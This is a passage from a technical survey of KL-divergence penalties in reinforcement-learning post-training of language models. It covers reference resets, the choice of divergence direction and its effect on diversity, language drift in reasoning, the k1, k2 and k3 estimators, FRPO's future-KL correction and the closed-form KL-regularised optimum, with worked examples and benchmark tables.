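A small fixed penalty hardly limits the best policy that training could reach. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses the known result that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the optimal policy under the penalised objective has e^(1/β) times the base model's odds of success on each prompt. With DeepSeekMath's β of 0.04, that factor is about 7 × 10¹⁰, enough to turn a success rate of one in a million into near certainty. If training with so small a penalty stalls, the cause is more likely to be the path training takes than a limit on the best policy it could reach.

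Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that the path can be very long. They study whether a policy keeps producing the best responses often enough to learn from them. In their example, the base model gives a best response at least one time in six, but gradient ascent on the expected reward can make that response exponentially rare before its probability recovers, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty against the base model.

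A case with three responses shows how this can begin. Suppose their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0, and their probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.865. Suppose also that a softmax computes the probabilities from a separate adjustable score for each response. The gradient for each score is then the response's probability times its advantage, which is 0.2 × 0.135 = 0.027 for the best response and 0.7 × 0.085 = 0.060 for the second best. The second-best response's score rises so much faster that the best response becomes less likely, even though it has the larger advantage and the average reward rises.

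This could not happen with one prompt and a reward of 0 or 1, because the average reward would be the probability of a correct response. The theorem therefore applies most directly to graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests passed, which NVIDIA used for code.

Huang and colleagues explain why a fixed penalty fails to prevent the collapse. The penalty must be weak for the policy to come close to the best reward, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has become very rare. With resets, the penalty can be strong. If training fully solves each round, it multiplies every response's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to 1. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round with β = 0.1, but each round moves the policy only a short way and is easier to solve. For simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, they prove that the number of steps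 grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the required accuracy.

These guarantees assume that training adjusts only a linear layer over fixed features and that β is about as large as the rewards. NVIDIA's β was thousands of times smaller, so the theory supports resets in general but doesn't establish why they helped in NVIDIA's training. By the same arithmetic, nothing limits the total distance from the original model as rounds accumulate, so a penalty with resets can steady each stage of training while offering little protection for what the original model could do.

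### Diversity and the direction of the divergence

An accurate checker does not reward a model for being able to solve a problem in several ways. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR often raises accuracy on a single attempt but lowers pass@k, because the policy concentrates on fewer solutions.

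The usual penalty, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), does little to prevent this. Suppose the reference uses two valid methods equally often and training reduces the second method's share to 1%. This divergence is then 0.64 nats, and it would reach only 0.69 if the method disappeared. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), is 1.61 nats at a share of 1% and 3.91 at 0.01%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The forward divergence also predicted forgetting best in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues.

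Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries and tested it on Bird, the benchmark for that task; on Spider, which has different databases; and on mathematics. They compared training without a penalty, with the usual penalty, with forward KL, and with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which measures each policy against the average of the two.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
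|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 60.0 | 69.0 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| JS divergence | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

With the usual KL penalty, the model kept more diversity on the training task than it did with no penalty, but it lost more of its mathematical ability. With forward KL or JS divergence, it kept almost all of that ability. Developers therefore can't assume that every KL penalty will reduce forgetting.

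Li and colleagues changed more than the direction of the divergence. Before training, they set aside the prompts that the model already solved in at least six of eight attempts. They applied forward KL or JS divergence only to stored correct responses to these prompts, and trained on the other prompts without a penalty. Because the stored responses are fixed, minimising forward KL on them amounts to supervised training on the model's own earlier answers. Some of the benefit may therefore come from practising problems the model could already solve, many of which dynamic sampling would discard. In one test, they set aside only the 692 prompts (8% of the data) that the model had solved in all eight attempts, and the JS version still beat GRPO and DAPO on both database benchmarks.

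Diversity does not always fall. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics raised its average score over several attempts from 65.4 to about 68 with GRPO, DAPO or the usual penalty, and to more than 70 with the other two divergences.

### Language drift and readable reasoning

A checker that sees only the final answer is also indifferent to the reasoning before it. Developers would like to read that reasoning, partly to monitor what a model intends to do, but RL-trained models sometimes write it in strange or illegible language. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as

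$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)],$$

where P_human is an unknown distribution of human-written reasoning and answers. This is drift from human language, not from π_ref.

Sullivan and Koller model RLVR as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, and supervised fine-tuning as any sequence whose prediction error on its training distribution never rises. Assuming that texts have finite length and that every possible text has nonzero probability under both the human distribution and the policies, they prove that RLVR permits unlimited language drift. The proof mixes the starting policy with one that always writes the least human-like reasoning followed by the best answer. As the second policy's share grows, the reward never falls and the drift goes to infinity. Drift under supervised fine-tuning has a finite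 limit because the loss also covers the reasoning text. The RLVR result shows that the reward allows drift, but Sullivan and Koller add that it does not make RLVR a cause of drift by itself.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that loosening any limit on language drift allows a strictly higher reward. They take this as a sign that readability can't improve without harming performance, but the proof is weaker evidence than that, because the drift can come entirely from the answers. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but errs only once in a thousand answers. Its language drift is 0.37 nats. At one error in a million, the drift is 1.06 nats, and it becomes infinite only if the model never errs, though the reasoning is perfectly readable in every case.

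Sullivan and Koller reply that if a model wrote human-like but mistaken reasoning and still reached correct answers on problems most people get wrong, its words would have changed meaning. A model could also learn to write the rare correct human derivations more often. This would count as drift in their measure, but the text would still be readable.

Their experiments test the claim that drift arises when a task requires new behaviour. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either DAPO or supervised fine-tuning, with five runs each. They then cut the chains of thought at ten points and asked three other small models to guess the final answer without seeing the question. Better guesses indicated more readable reasoning.

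Llama and Gemma, which could solve very few problems before training, produced less readable reasoning after RL than after supervised training. The area between the two readability curves was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma, and the gap remained when the researchers compared checkpoints of similar accuracy. The difference was close to zero for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. RL-trained Llama and Gemma models also had more trouble reading the reasoning of other runs of the same model, which suggests that each run drifted in a different direction.

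The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it comes from three small models and one dataset. The supervised models had also trained on written solutions, so they could be expected to reason more conventionally. The experiments did not test the trade-off between drift and reward or vary a KL penalty. A limit on the usual divergence would not bound language drift in this sense, since that divergence can stay finite even when a policy drops a human phrasing altogether.

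### Current practice

Huang and colleagues note that the recipes for leading open models show little consensus on basic choices such as the training objective. Many smaller projects omit the penalty, but not always on principle. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a science and mathematics model without one because a reference model would not fit in the memory of its two GPUs. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, kept the KL term in its formula but set β to zero. According to Huang and colleagues, the training objective of the Kimi models fits log-ratios to rewards, which implicitly builds in both a KL penalty and reference resets.

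*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) varies the strength of the KL penalty by domain. For mathematics and some other domains, a weak penalty or none could give better results. The developers trained reasoning, tool use and human preferences together in one RL stage. General tasks still relied on a reward model, so a single β would have ignored differences in how reliable the rewards were. To keep the reasoning readable, they used a separate reward for language consistency, which targets readability more directly than a penalty on distance from an earlier model.

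They also corrected GRPO's estimate of the penalty by multiplying each token's estimate by its probability ratio to π_old. The gradient then contains the log-ratio to π_ref instead of the unbounded ratio. For the token that has become 10,000 times less likely, the push falls from about 10,000β to 9.2β, before scaling by the ratio to π_old. The developers say the old estimator's noisy updates had degraded samples and destabilised training.

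*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a different use of KL divergence in the training of DeepSeek-V4. One model learns from several specialist models by matching their token probabilities on its own responses. The developers compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary because estimates from sampled tokens were too noisy. The divergence pulls the model towards the specialists, whose abilities it should acquire, rather than towards an earlier version of itself.

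DeepSeek-V3.2's objective also filters responses using their drift from the rollout policy, π_old. If a response has a negative advantage and its average log-ratio to π_old is below a set threshold, the trainer drops its reward term. This effectively gives each whole response a drift weight of 0 or 1.

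## How a KL penalty assigns credit to single tokens: GRPO and FRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but its KL penalty depends on each token's own probability. The total weight therefore differs from token to token, so even an ordinary KL penalty assigns credit to single tokens, based on drift rather than reward.

The size of that credit depends on how the penalty is implemented. Trainers can choose among several formulas for estimating the divergence from sampled tokens, and can either add the estimate to the reward or differentiate it as part of the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises. They can also penalise a token for the drift of later tokens, which GRPO does not do. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that the correct gradient includes this later drift. Their method, FRPO, adds it to GRPO.

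### Three estimates of one divergence

In 2020 the researcher John Schulman described three estimates of KL(π_θ‖π_ref) that need only the sampled token. With u for the token's probability under π_ref divided by its probability under π_θ, they are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u.$$

The first, k1, is the log-ratio, which InstructGPT used. DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO with k3. The table applies all three to the three-token response from the first section, in which π_θ moved token 2 from 0.20 to 0.36 and token 3 from 0.80 to 0.72. The last column averages over the two possible tokens at position 3.

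| Estimate | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.588 | −0.105 | 0.018 |
| k2 | 0 | 0.173 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| k3 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.006 | 0.018 |

The true divergence at position 3 is 0.018, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly too high. k3 is appealing because it has low noise. For the two tokens at position 3, k1 is −0.105 and 0.336, while k3 is 0.006 and 0.051. The standard deviation of k3 is about a tenth of k1's, and k3 is never negative.

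That advantage can disappear when the two policies are far apart. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 samples from a narrow normal distribution to estimate its divergence from a much wider one, which was truly 1.13. In four repetitions, k1 was always within 0.01 of the true value, while k3 ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. The average of k3 depends on rare samples with a very large u, and even 10,000 draws contained too few of them.

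### In the reward or in the loss

An accurate KL estimate can still give a poor penalty, because training uses only the gradient. When the penalty is in the reward, the trainer treats the estimate as a fixed number and multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by it, as it does with the reward. When the penalty is in the loss, the trainer differentiates the estimate itself.

Liu and colleagues compare both methods with the exact gradient of the divergence,

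$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\right].$$

With k1 in the reward, the multiplier on ∇log π_θ is the log-ratio, which gives the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 for every token. Because probabilities sum to 1, ∇log π_θ averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but has no effect on average. With k2 in the loss, the multiplier is again the log-ratio, so the expected gradient is the same as for k1 in the reward. With k3 in the loss, the multiplier is 1 − u.

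Position 3 shows the difference. Suppose a softmax computes the two probabilities from two adjustable scores. The last column below is the derivative of the penalty with respect to token 3's score. A negative value means reducing the penalty raises the token's probability back towards its old value of 0.80.

| Penalty | Multiplier for token 3 | Multiplier for the alternative | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
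| k1 in the reward | −0.105 | 0.336 | −0.089 |
| k2 in the loss | −0.105 | 0.336 | −0.089 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.111 | 0.286 | −0.080 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.006 | 0.051 | −0.009 |

GRPO's k3 loss gives nearly the correct multiplier here because the policy is still near the reference, but the two multipliers diverge as the policy moves away. If training raises a strange token's probability from one in a million to one half, the log-ratio is 13.1, but 1 − u is just under 1. GRPO's penalty is then about 13 times weaker than the correct one, on the kind of text that the penalty in RLHF is meant to discourage. For a token that has become much less likely, 1 − u is far too large in magnitude. According to Liu and colleagues, ProRL used k2 in its loss. The k2 multiplier for such tokens grows only with the log-ratio, so these tokens probably do not explain why the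 penalty came to dominate ProRL's loss.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that k3 in the loss follows, on average, the gradient of the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), at each position. In the example that gradient is 0.72 − 0.80 = −0.08, as in the table. GRPO's formula specifies the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), but its usual implementation reduces the forward one. The forward divergence should in principle preserve solutions that the policy is becoming less likely to produce. But a token contributes only when the policy samples it, which rarely happens once its probability is close to zero.

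With k3 in the reward, the expected gradient is the correct gradient minus the gradient of the forward KL. The two nearly cancel at position 3, and when the policy is farther from the reference, the result can have the wrong sign. Suppose the reference gives a token probability 0.5 and the policy now gives it 0.01. The token's k1 is −3.9, which acts as a bonus and raises its probability. Its k3 is 45.1, so each time the policy samples the token, it receives a large penalty that lowers the token's probability further.

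GRPO's penalty is also wrong when the policy has changed since it generated the responses. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, point out that the penalty lacks the importance weight ρ that corrects the reward term for this change. DeepSeek-V3.2's correction adds this weight. When the trainer differentiates ρ along with k3, the product rule adds k3 to the multiplier 1 − u, which turns it into the log-ratio. This works even on the first update, when ρ equals 1, because ρ still has a gradient.

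### What the choice does in training

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 7,300 mathematics problems, with one update per batch so that the data were never stale. As predicted, k1 in the loss made little difference to scores. The larger model averaged 41.8 on mathematics benchmarks with k1 and 41.4 without a penalty. It drifted farther from the reference late in training, which is consistent with k1 adding only noise.

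The correct penalty, k2 in the loss, did worst on those benchmarks. The larger model averaged 29.6 with k2 and 31.4 with k3, although k2 kept it closer to the reference and made training steadier. But β was 0.5 in all these runs, more than ten times DeepSeekMath's value and 500 times DeepSeek-R1's. At that strength, a correct penalty mostly prevents learning. The experiment confirms the analysis of the gradients but gives little guidance on which penalty to use when β is small.

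*A Comedy of Estimators* covers a wider range of β, from 0.05 to 1. Its experiments train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school competition mathematics, again mostly without stale data.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores of the four |
| k3 in the loss | Forward KL at each token | Stable, with lower scores |
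| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for Qwen at β of 0.3 and 1, and for Llama at every β except 0.1 |
| k3 in the reward | Correct minus forward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

At β = 0.05, models trained with k1 in the reward had higher average scores than those trained with k3 in the loss. The relative gains for Qwen were 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level science questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Scores fell as β rose with either estimator.

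The researchers also tested the theory by putting the same estimate in both the reward and the loss. This supplies both parts of the full gradient, one from differentiating the estimate and one from the change in which responses occur. Training with k3 had collapsed when it was used only in the reward, but k3 in both places did better than in the loss alone, so the problem was the missing part of the gradient rather than k3 itself.

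In separate experiments, the policy trained on responses from much older snapshots. None of the four penalties has a correct gradient in this setting, but training was stable with the same two. Training without a penalty was unstable, so a penalty can help with stale data even when a program checks the answers.

### The drift that a token leads to

The proof by Liu and colleagues that k1 in the reward is equivalent to k2 in the loss treats a whole response as one action. Trainers usually compute a penalty in the loss token by token, which breaks the equivalence. k1 in the reward then multiplies each token's gradient by the log-ratio of the whole response, while k2 in the loss multiplies it by that token's log-ratio alone.

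The second version omits the effect of early tokens on later divergence. Suppose a response has two possible openings, A and B, and both the policy and the reference choose each one half the time. After B, the policy writes exactly as the reference does. After A, the rest of its response diverges from the reference by 2 nats, so the total divergence is half of that, or 1 nat. If the policy chose A only 40% of the time, the later text would contribute 0.8 nats and the changed opening would add 0.02, for a total of 0.82. Choosing A less often therefore reduces the divergence, but a local penalty does not push the policy to do so, because the opening's probability is the same under both policies. The penalty can only make the text after A more like the reference.

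Yao and colleagues derive the missing pull in three steps. The KL divergence for whole responses is the sum of a response's token log-ratios, averaged over responses sampled from the policy.

1. Differentiating the log-ratios themselves gives zero on average, as it did for k1 in the loss.
2. Changing the probability of a token also changes which responses occur. This multiplies each token's gradient by the sum of all the log-ratios in the response.
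3. The log-ratios before token t are already fixed when the policy chooses that token, so their contribution averages to zero and the trainer can drop them.

What remains for token t is its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\Big(\sum_{j\ge t}\delta_j\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad \delta_j=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}.$$

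The inner sum is the future-KL, here measured against π_ref. In the example, the future sum averages 2 for responses that begin with A and is 0 for those that begin with B, so the penalty now pushes A down. If the drift after A makes the answer correct, the advantage pushes A up, and β determines which effect is stronger.

This omission is separate from the problem of stale data. An importance weight corrects for the policy that generated the tokens, but it does not add the later log-ratios. Choosing a better local formula does not help either. Yao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for penalties computed from any smooth convex function of u, and a local loss leaves out the future part in each case.

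The sum predates Yao and colleagues, who add an account of where it belongs in GRPO. Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards and penalties that follow it. PPO-based RLHF already does this for the log-ratios by placing them in the reward, as does k1 in the reward in *A Comedy of Estimators*. Some of that estimator's lead over GRPO's local k3 may come from the later log-ratios, although the comparison also changed the direction of the divergence.

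### Why GRPO's penalty cannot go in the reward

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes it difficult to include future drift by simply subtracting β times the log-ratios from each response's reward before computing the advantages.

Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. In a large group the rewards have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1−p)). The average GRPO gradient is then

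$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big).$$

GRPO thus maximises 2 arcsin √p for each prompt, rather than the success rate p. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards makes the reward's gradient 2 times as large at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 times at 10% and 10 times at 1%, which gives hard prompts more influence.

A KL penalty inside the reward is divided by the same standard deviation. If the penalty is small enough to leave the standard deviation nearly unchanged, its effective strength would be about 2β on a prompt that the model solves half the time and 10β on one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. A larger penalty also changes the standard deviation, and therefore the weight on correctness. Yao and colleagues prove that putting KL in the reward gives the intended objective, utility minus β times KL, only when the utility is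 linear in p, so it does not give that objective for the arcsine utility.

The distortion is greatest when every response is correct. Suppose five correct responses have total log-ratios of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. With KL in the reward, the advantages are about 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41. Any positive β gives the same values, because it scales both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation, and so cancels. Dividing all five log-ratios by 100 would not change the advantages either. A tiny difference in drift can therefore produce as large an update as the difference between a right and a wrong answer would. Every token in a response also receives the same advantage, so the advantages don't show which tokens led to the drift.

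In experiments by Yao and colleagues, putting KL in the reward made training collapse on all three models they tried. This seems to contradict *A Comedy of Estimators*, where k1 in the reward was the best choice. The likely explanation is that the runs in *A Comedy of Estimators* subtracted an average reward but did not divide by a standard deviation, so the utility was p itself and the penalty kept its strength. Neither paper tested this directly by switching the division on and off with everything else fixed.

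### FRPO's update on three tokens

FRPO computes GRPO's advantage from the original rewards and subtracts the future sum afterwards:

$$\hat A^{\mathrm{FRPO}}_{i,t}=\hat A_i-\beta\sum_{j\ge t}\delta_{i,j}.$$

The trainer treats the result as a constant and applies GRPO's usual importance weighting and clipping. Computing the sum requires no critic or extra pass through a model, and Yao and colleagues say the change takes about ten lines of code.

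The table shows the total weight on each token of the example, for a correct response with advantage 1 and β = 0.1. It omits the ratio to π_old to isolate the penalty.

| Token | Log-ratio to π_ref | GRPO with local k3 | Local k2 | Whole-response k1 | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.956 | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 3 | −0.105 | 1.011 | 1.011 | 0.952 | 1.011 |

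For token 1, the log-ratios from that token to the end add up to 0.482, so FRPO subtracts 0.048 even though the token's own probability has not changed. The sum is the same for token 2. For token 3, only its own negative log-ratio remains, so its weight rises slightly above 1. The whole-response version has the same average gradient as FRPO, but it adds noise because it also penalizes token 3 for the earlier drift of token 2.

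It is impossible to tell from one response whether token 1 caused the drift that followed it. The correction works only on average over many responses, when some first tokens lead to larger sums of log-ratios than others. If every possible first token leads to the same drift, the penalties cancel on average and add only noise. Penalties on early tokens in long responses sum the most log-ratios, so they are likely to be the noisiest.

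The effect of β also depends on the length of the sum. With FRPO's β of 0.01, an average log-ratio of 0.01 over 4,000 remaining tokens subtracts 0.4 from the first token's advantage. A local penalty with the same β would subtract about 0.0001 from a token with that log-ratio. Over a long enough response, FRPO's term can exceed the advantage and reverse the direction of a token's update. FIPO also uses a future sum, but as a positive multiplier, so the advantage keeps its sign.

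In practice, Yao and colleagues compute the log-ratios from the rollout probabilities and keep them fixed for the batch. In the example, the sums would then be 0.405, 0.405 and 0, and the weights 0.959, 0.959 and 1. Because the reference is the frozen starting model, these sums include drift from the whole run. FRPO can therefore have an effect even with a single update per batch, when every log-ratio to π_old is still zero.

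### Results on three Qwen3 models

Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 of DAPO's mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt. The largest model has 30 billion parameters and is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The table gives pass@16 in percent.

| Model and training | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
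|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, before RL | 69.7 | 12.9 | 7.2 | 52.8 | 38.8 | 36.0 |
| 1.7B, no KL | 78.6 | 25.8 | 16.8 | 69.7 | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| 1.7B, KL in the loss | 77.1 | 27.2 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 54.9 | 46.4 |
| 1.7B, FRPO | 85.3 | 27.0 | 20.3 | 74.5 | 59.1 | 47.2 |
| 4B, before RL | 71.0 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 71.4 | 52.3 | 47.0 |
| 4B, no KL | 86.2 | 29.4 | 34.2 | 85.7 | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| 4B, KL in the loss | 91.1 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 90.1 | 72.5 | 58.6 |
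| 4B, FRPO | 92.9 | 41.1 | 42.2 | 92.4 | 72.2 | 58.6 |
| 30B, before RL | 87.8 | 35.3 | 21.0 | 76.7 | 61.4 | 51.7 |
| 30B, no KL | 91.6 | 53.1 | 27.5 | 91.4 | 66.3 | 57.5 |
| 30B, KL in the loss | 90.2 | 51.3 | 22.0 | 89.1 | 62.9 | 55.5 |
| 30B, FRPO | 96.1 | 63.9 | 45.2 | 94.3 | 77.7 | 58.7 |

For the 30B model, FRPO scores highest on all six benchmarks, with a wide margin on both AIME competitions. For the 4B model, the local penalty beats FRPO by 5 points on AIME24 and 9 on AIME25, and the other differences are small. The 1.7B model's results are mixed. Yao and colleagues suggest that this model may be near the limit of what it can learn with their training budget and settings.

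Average accuracy over 16 attempts shows a similar pattern. On AIME24, the 30B model averaged 32.1% with FRPO, 24.2% without a penalty, and 22.3% with the local penalty. For the 4B model, the local penalty had the highest average on all six benchmarks.

The ordinary penalty's effects are just as inconsistent. Removing it, as DAPO does, improved every score of the 30B model but lowered the 4B model's AIME24 score by 17 points. These runs don't show whether reasoning training needs a penalty in general.

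Some of the differences may be due to chance or tuning. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The standard deviations reported for the AIME scores are mostly 2 to 4 points, but they come from resampling the models' answers and don't include variation between training runs. The published settings include β for FRPO but not for the local penalty. Since the two methods respond so differently to β, comparing them at a single β each cannot separate the effect of the future sum from the effect of a stronger or weaker penalty.

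With FRPO, the 30B model also ended training with higher entropy and lower PPO-KL, which Yao and colleagues describe as less drift from the reference policy. In common training software, however, PPO-KL measures drift from the rollout policy, so the lower value may mean that the policy took smaller steps within each batch, not that it ended closer to the starting model.

### Why FRPO uses the signed log-ratio

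FRPO sums k1 rather than k3, although k3 is less noisy. Yao and colleagues explain that a sum of k1 log-ratios can be positive or negative, so it can lower or raise a token's weight, whereas a sum of k3 values is never negative and can only lower it. In the example, using k3 gives sums of 0.149, 0.149 and 0.006 and weights of 0.985, 0.985 and 0.999. Token 3, which has become less likely than under the reference, loses a little weight with k3. With k1 it gains some, which helps to restore its probability.

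This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to later tokens. At every later position, k1 and k3 have the same expected value, so they add the same expected penalty to an earlier token. The error that remains after averaging is in the token's own term. The general theorem in the same paper implies that a correct k3 version would use the log-ratio for the current token and k3 only for later tokens. The variant the researchers describe uses k3 for both, which repeats the mistake of putting k3 in the reward.

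Yao and colleagues' tests on the 1.7B model do not clearly favour either estimator, as each scored higher on three of the six benchmarks. The k3 variant reached 32.2 on AIME24 and 79.2 on AMC23, above FRPO's 27.0 and 74.5, but only 11.8 on AIME25, where FRPO reached 20.3. They also tried to centre the k3 sums by subtracting the batch's average KL per token, multiplied by the number of tokens left. This lowered five of the six scores, and they suspect that the average was too crude a baseline. The forward version of k3, which reverses the direction of the divergence, scored below the usual one on every benchmark except AIME25. They think it kept the policy's entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

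## When the log-ratio equals an advantage: the optimum of KL-regularised training

FRPO subtracts log-ratios from the advantage as a penalty. When a policy is optimal under a KL penalty, however, β times its log-ratio to π_ref is itself an advantage. This identity is the main theoretical reason to treat drift as a signal.

### The optimum in closed form

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

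$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The second form uses r = β log e^(r/β) to move the reward inside the logarithm. The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, gives one:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\|\pi^*].$$

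KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π* is the unique optimum and β log Z is the highest possible value of the objective. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, takes the logarithm of this solution and rearranges it:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}=r(y)-\beta\log Z.$$

The right-hand side is the reward minus a baseline that is the same for every response to the prompt, so it is an advantage. The table shows an example with three possible responses and β = 1.

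| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × e^reward | π* | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.330 | −0.416 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.538 | 0.584 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.132 | −0.416 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.515, and log Z is 0.416. Responses 1 and 3 have the same log-ratio because they have the same reward, although response 1 loses far more probability.

The baseline of 0.416 is the average reward under π*, 0.538, minus the KL penalty of 0.122. It also differs from the average reward under the reference, which is 0.3. The advantage therefore averages 0.122 over π*'s own actions, whereas a textbook advantage averages zero over the policy's own actions. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) points out that a trainer can estimate the baseline before any training by averaging e^(r/β) over responses from the reference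 policy.

### Credit for single tokens

The identity also holds for each token. Let V*(s) be the baseline for a partial response s, computed from the ways in which the reference might complete it. If token a extends s to s′, then

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=V^*(s')-V^*(s).$$

Suppose the reference starts a response with opening A or opening B, each half the time. Its answer is correct 60% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. With β = 1, V* is 0.471 at the start, 0.709 after A and 0.159 after B. A's log-ratio is therefore 0.238 and B's is −0.312. After A, a correct answer adds 0.291 to the log-ratio and a wrong one subtracts 0.709.

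Opening A gets positive credit even when the response ends in a wrong answer, because the opening made a correct answer more likely. GRPO would give the opening and the later mistake the same negative advantage. At the optimum, the log-ratios therefore solve a credit assignment problem that GRPO does not.

The log-ratios from any token to the end of the response add up to (r − V*(s))/β, where s is the text before that token. This sum is the future-KL that FRPO subtracts. Subtracting β times this sum from an unscaled reward leaves V*(s), which does not depend on the token chosen, so the average update at the optimum is zero.

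### How advantage-weighted regression absorbs the penalty

A trainer can also fit π* by supervised learning. Suppose the reference policy in the three-response example produces 1,000 responses: 500, 300 and 200 of the three kinds. Weighting each response by e^(r/β)/Z, which is 0.66 for reward 0 and 1.79 for reward 1, changes these counts to 330, 538 and 132. A model trained to imitate the weighted sample learns π* without a KL term in its loss, because the weights already include the effect of the penalty.

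The method came from robotics. In *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, Peters and Schaal (2007) trained simulated robot arms by repeatedly weighting sampled movements by an exponential function of reward, then refitting the policy to the weighted samples. Their derivation had no explicit KL constraint. In *Fitted Q-iteration by Advantage Weighted Regression*, Neumann and Peters replaced the reward with the advantage, so the weights reflected long-term results. They also divided the advantage by its standard deviation, as GRPO later did.

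Peng and colleagues derived their version by limiting the KL divergence from the data-collecting policy. The optimum under that limit, π*, is the data-collecting policy times e^(A/β), rescaled to sum to 1. They fit the trainable policy π_θ to π* by minimising KL(π*‖π_θ). This objective becomes imitation with weights e^(A/β) when rewritten as an average over the stored data.

In practice they kept β fixed and ignored the rescaling factor. They also capped the weights, because the exponential occasionally became so large that the gradients exploded.

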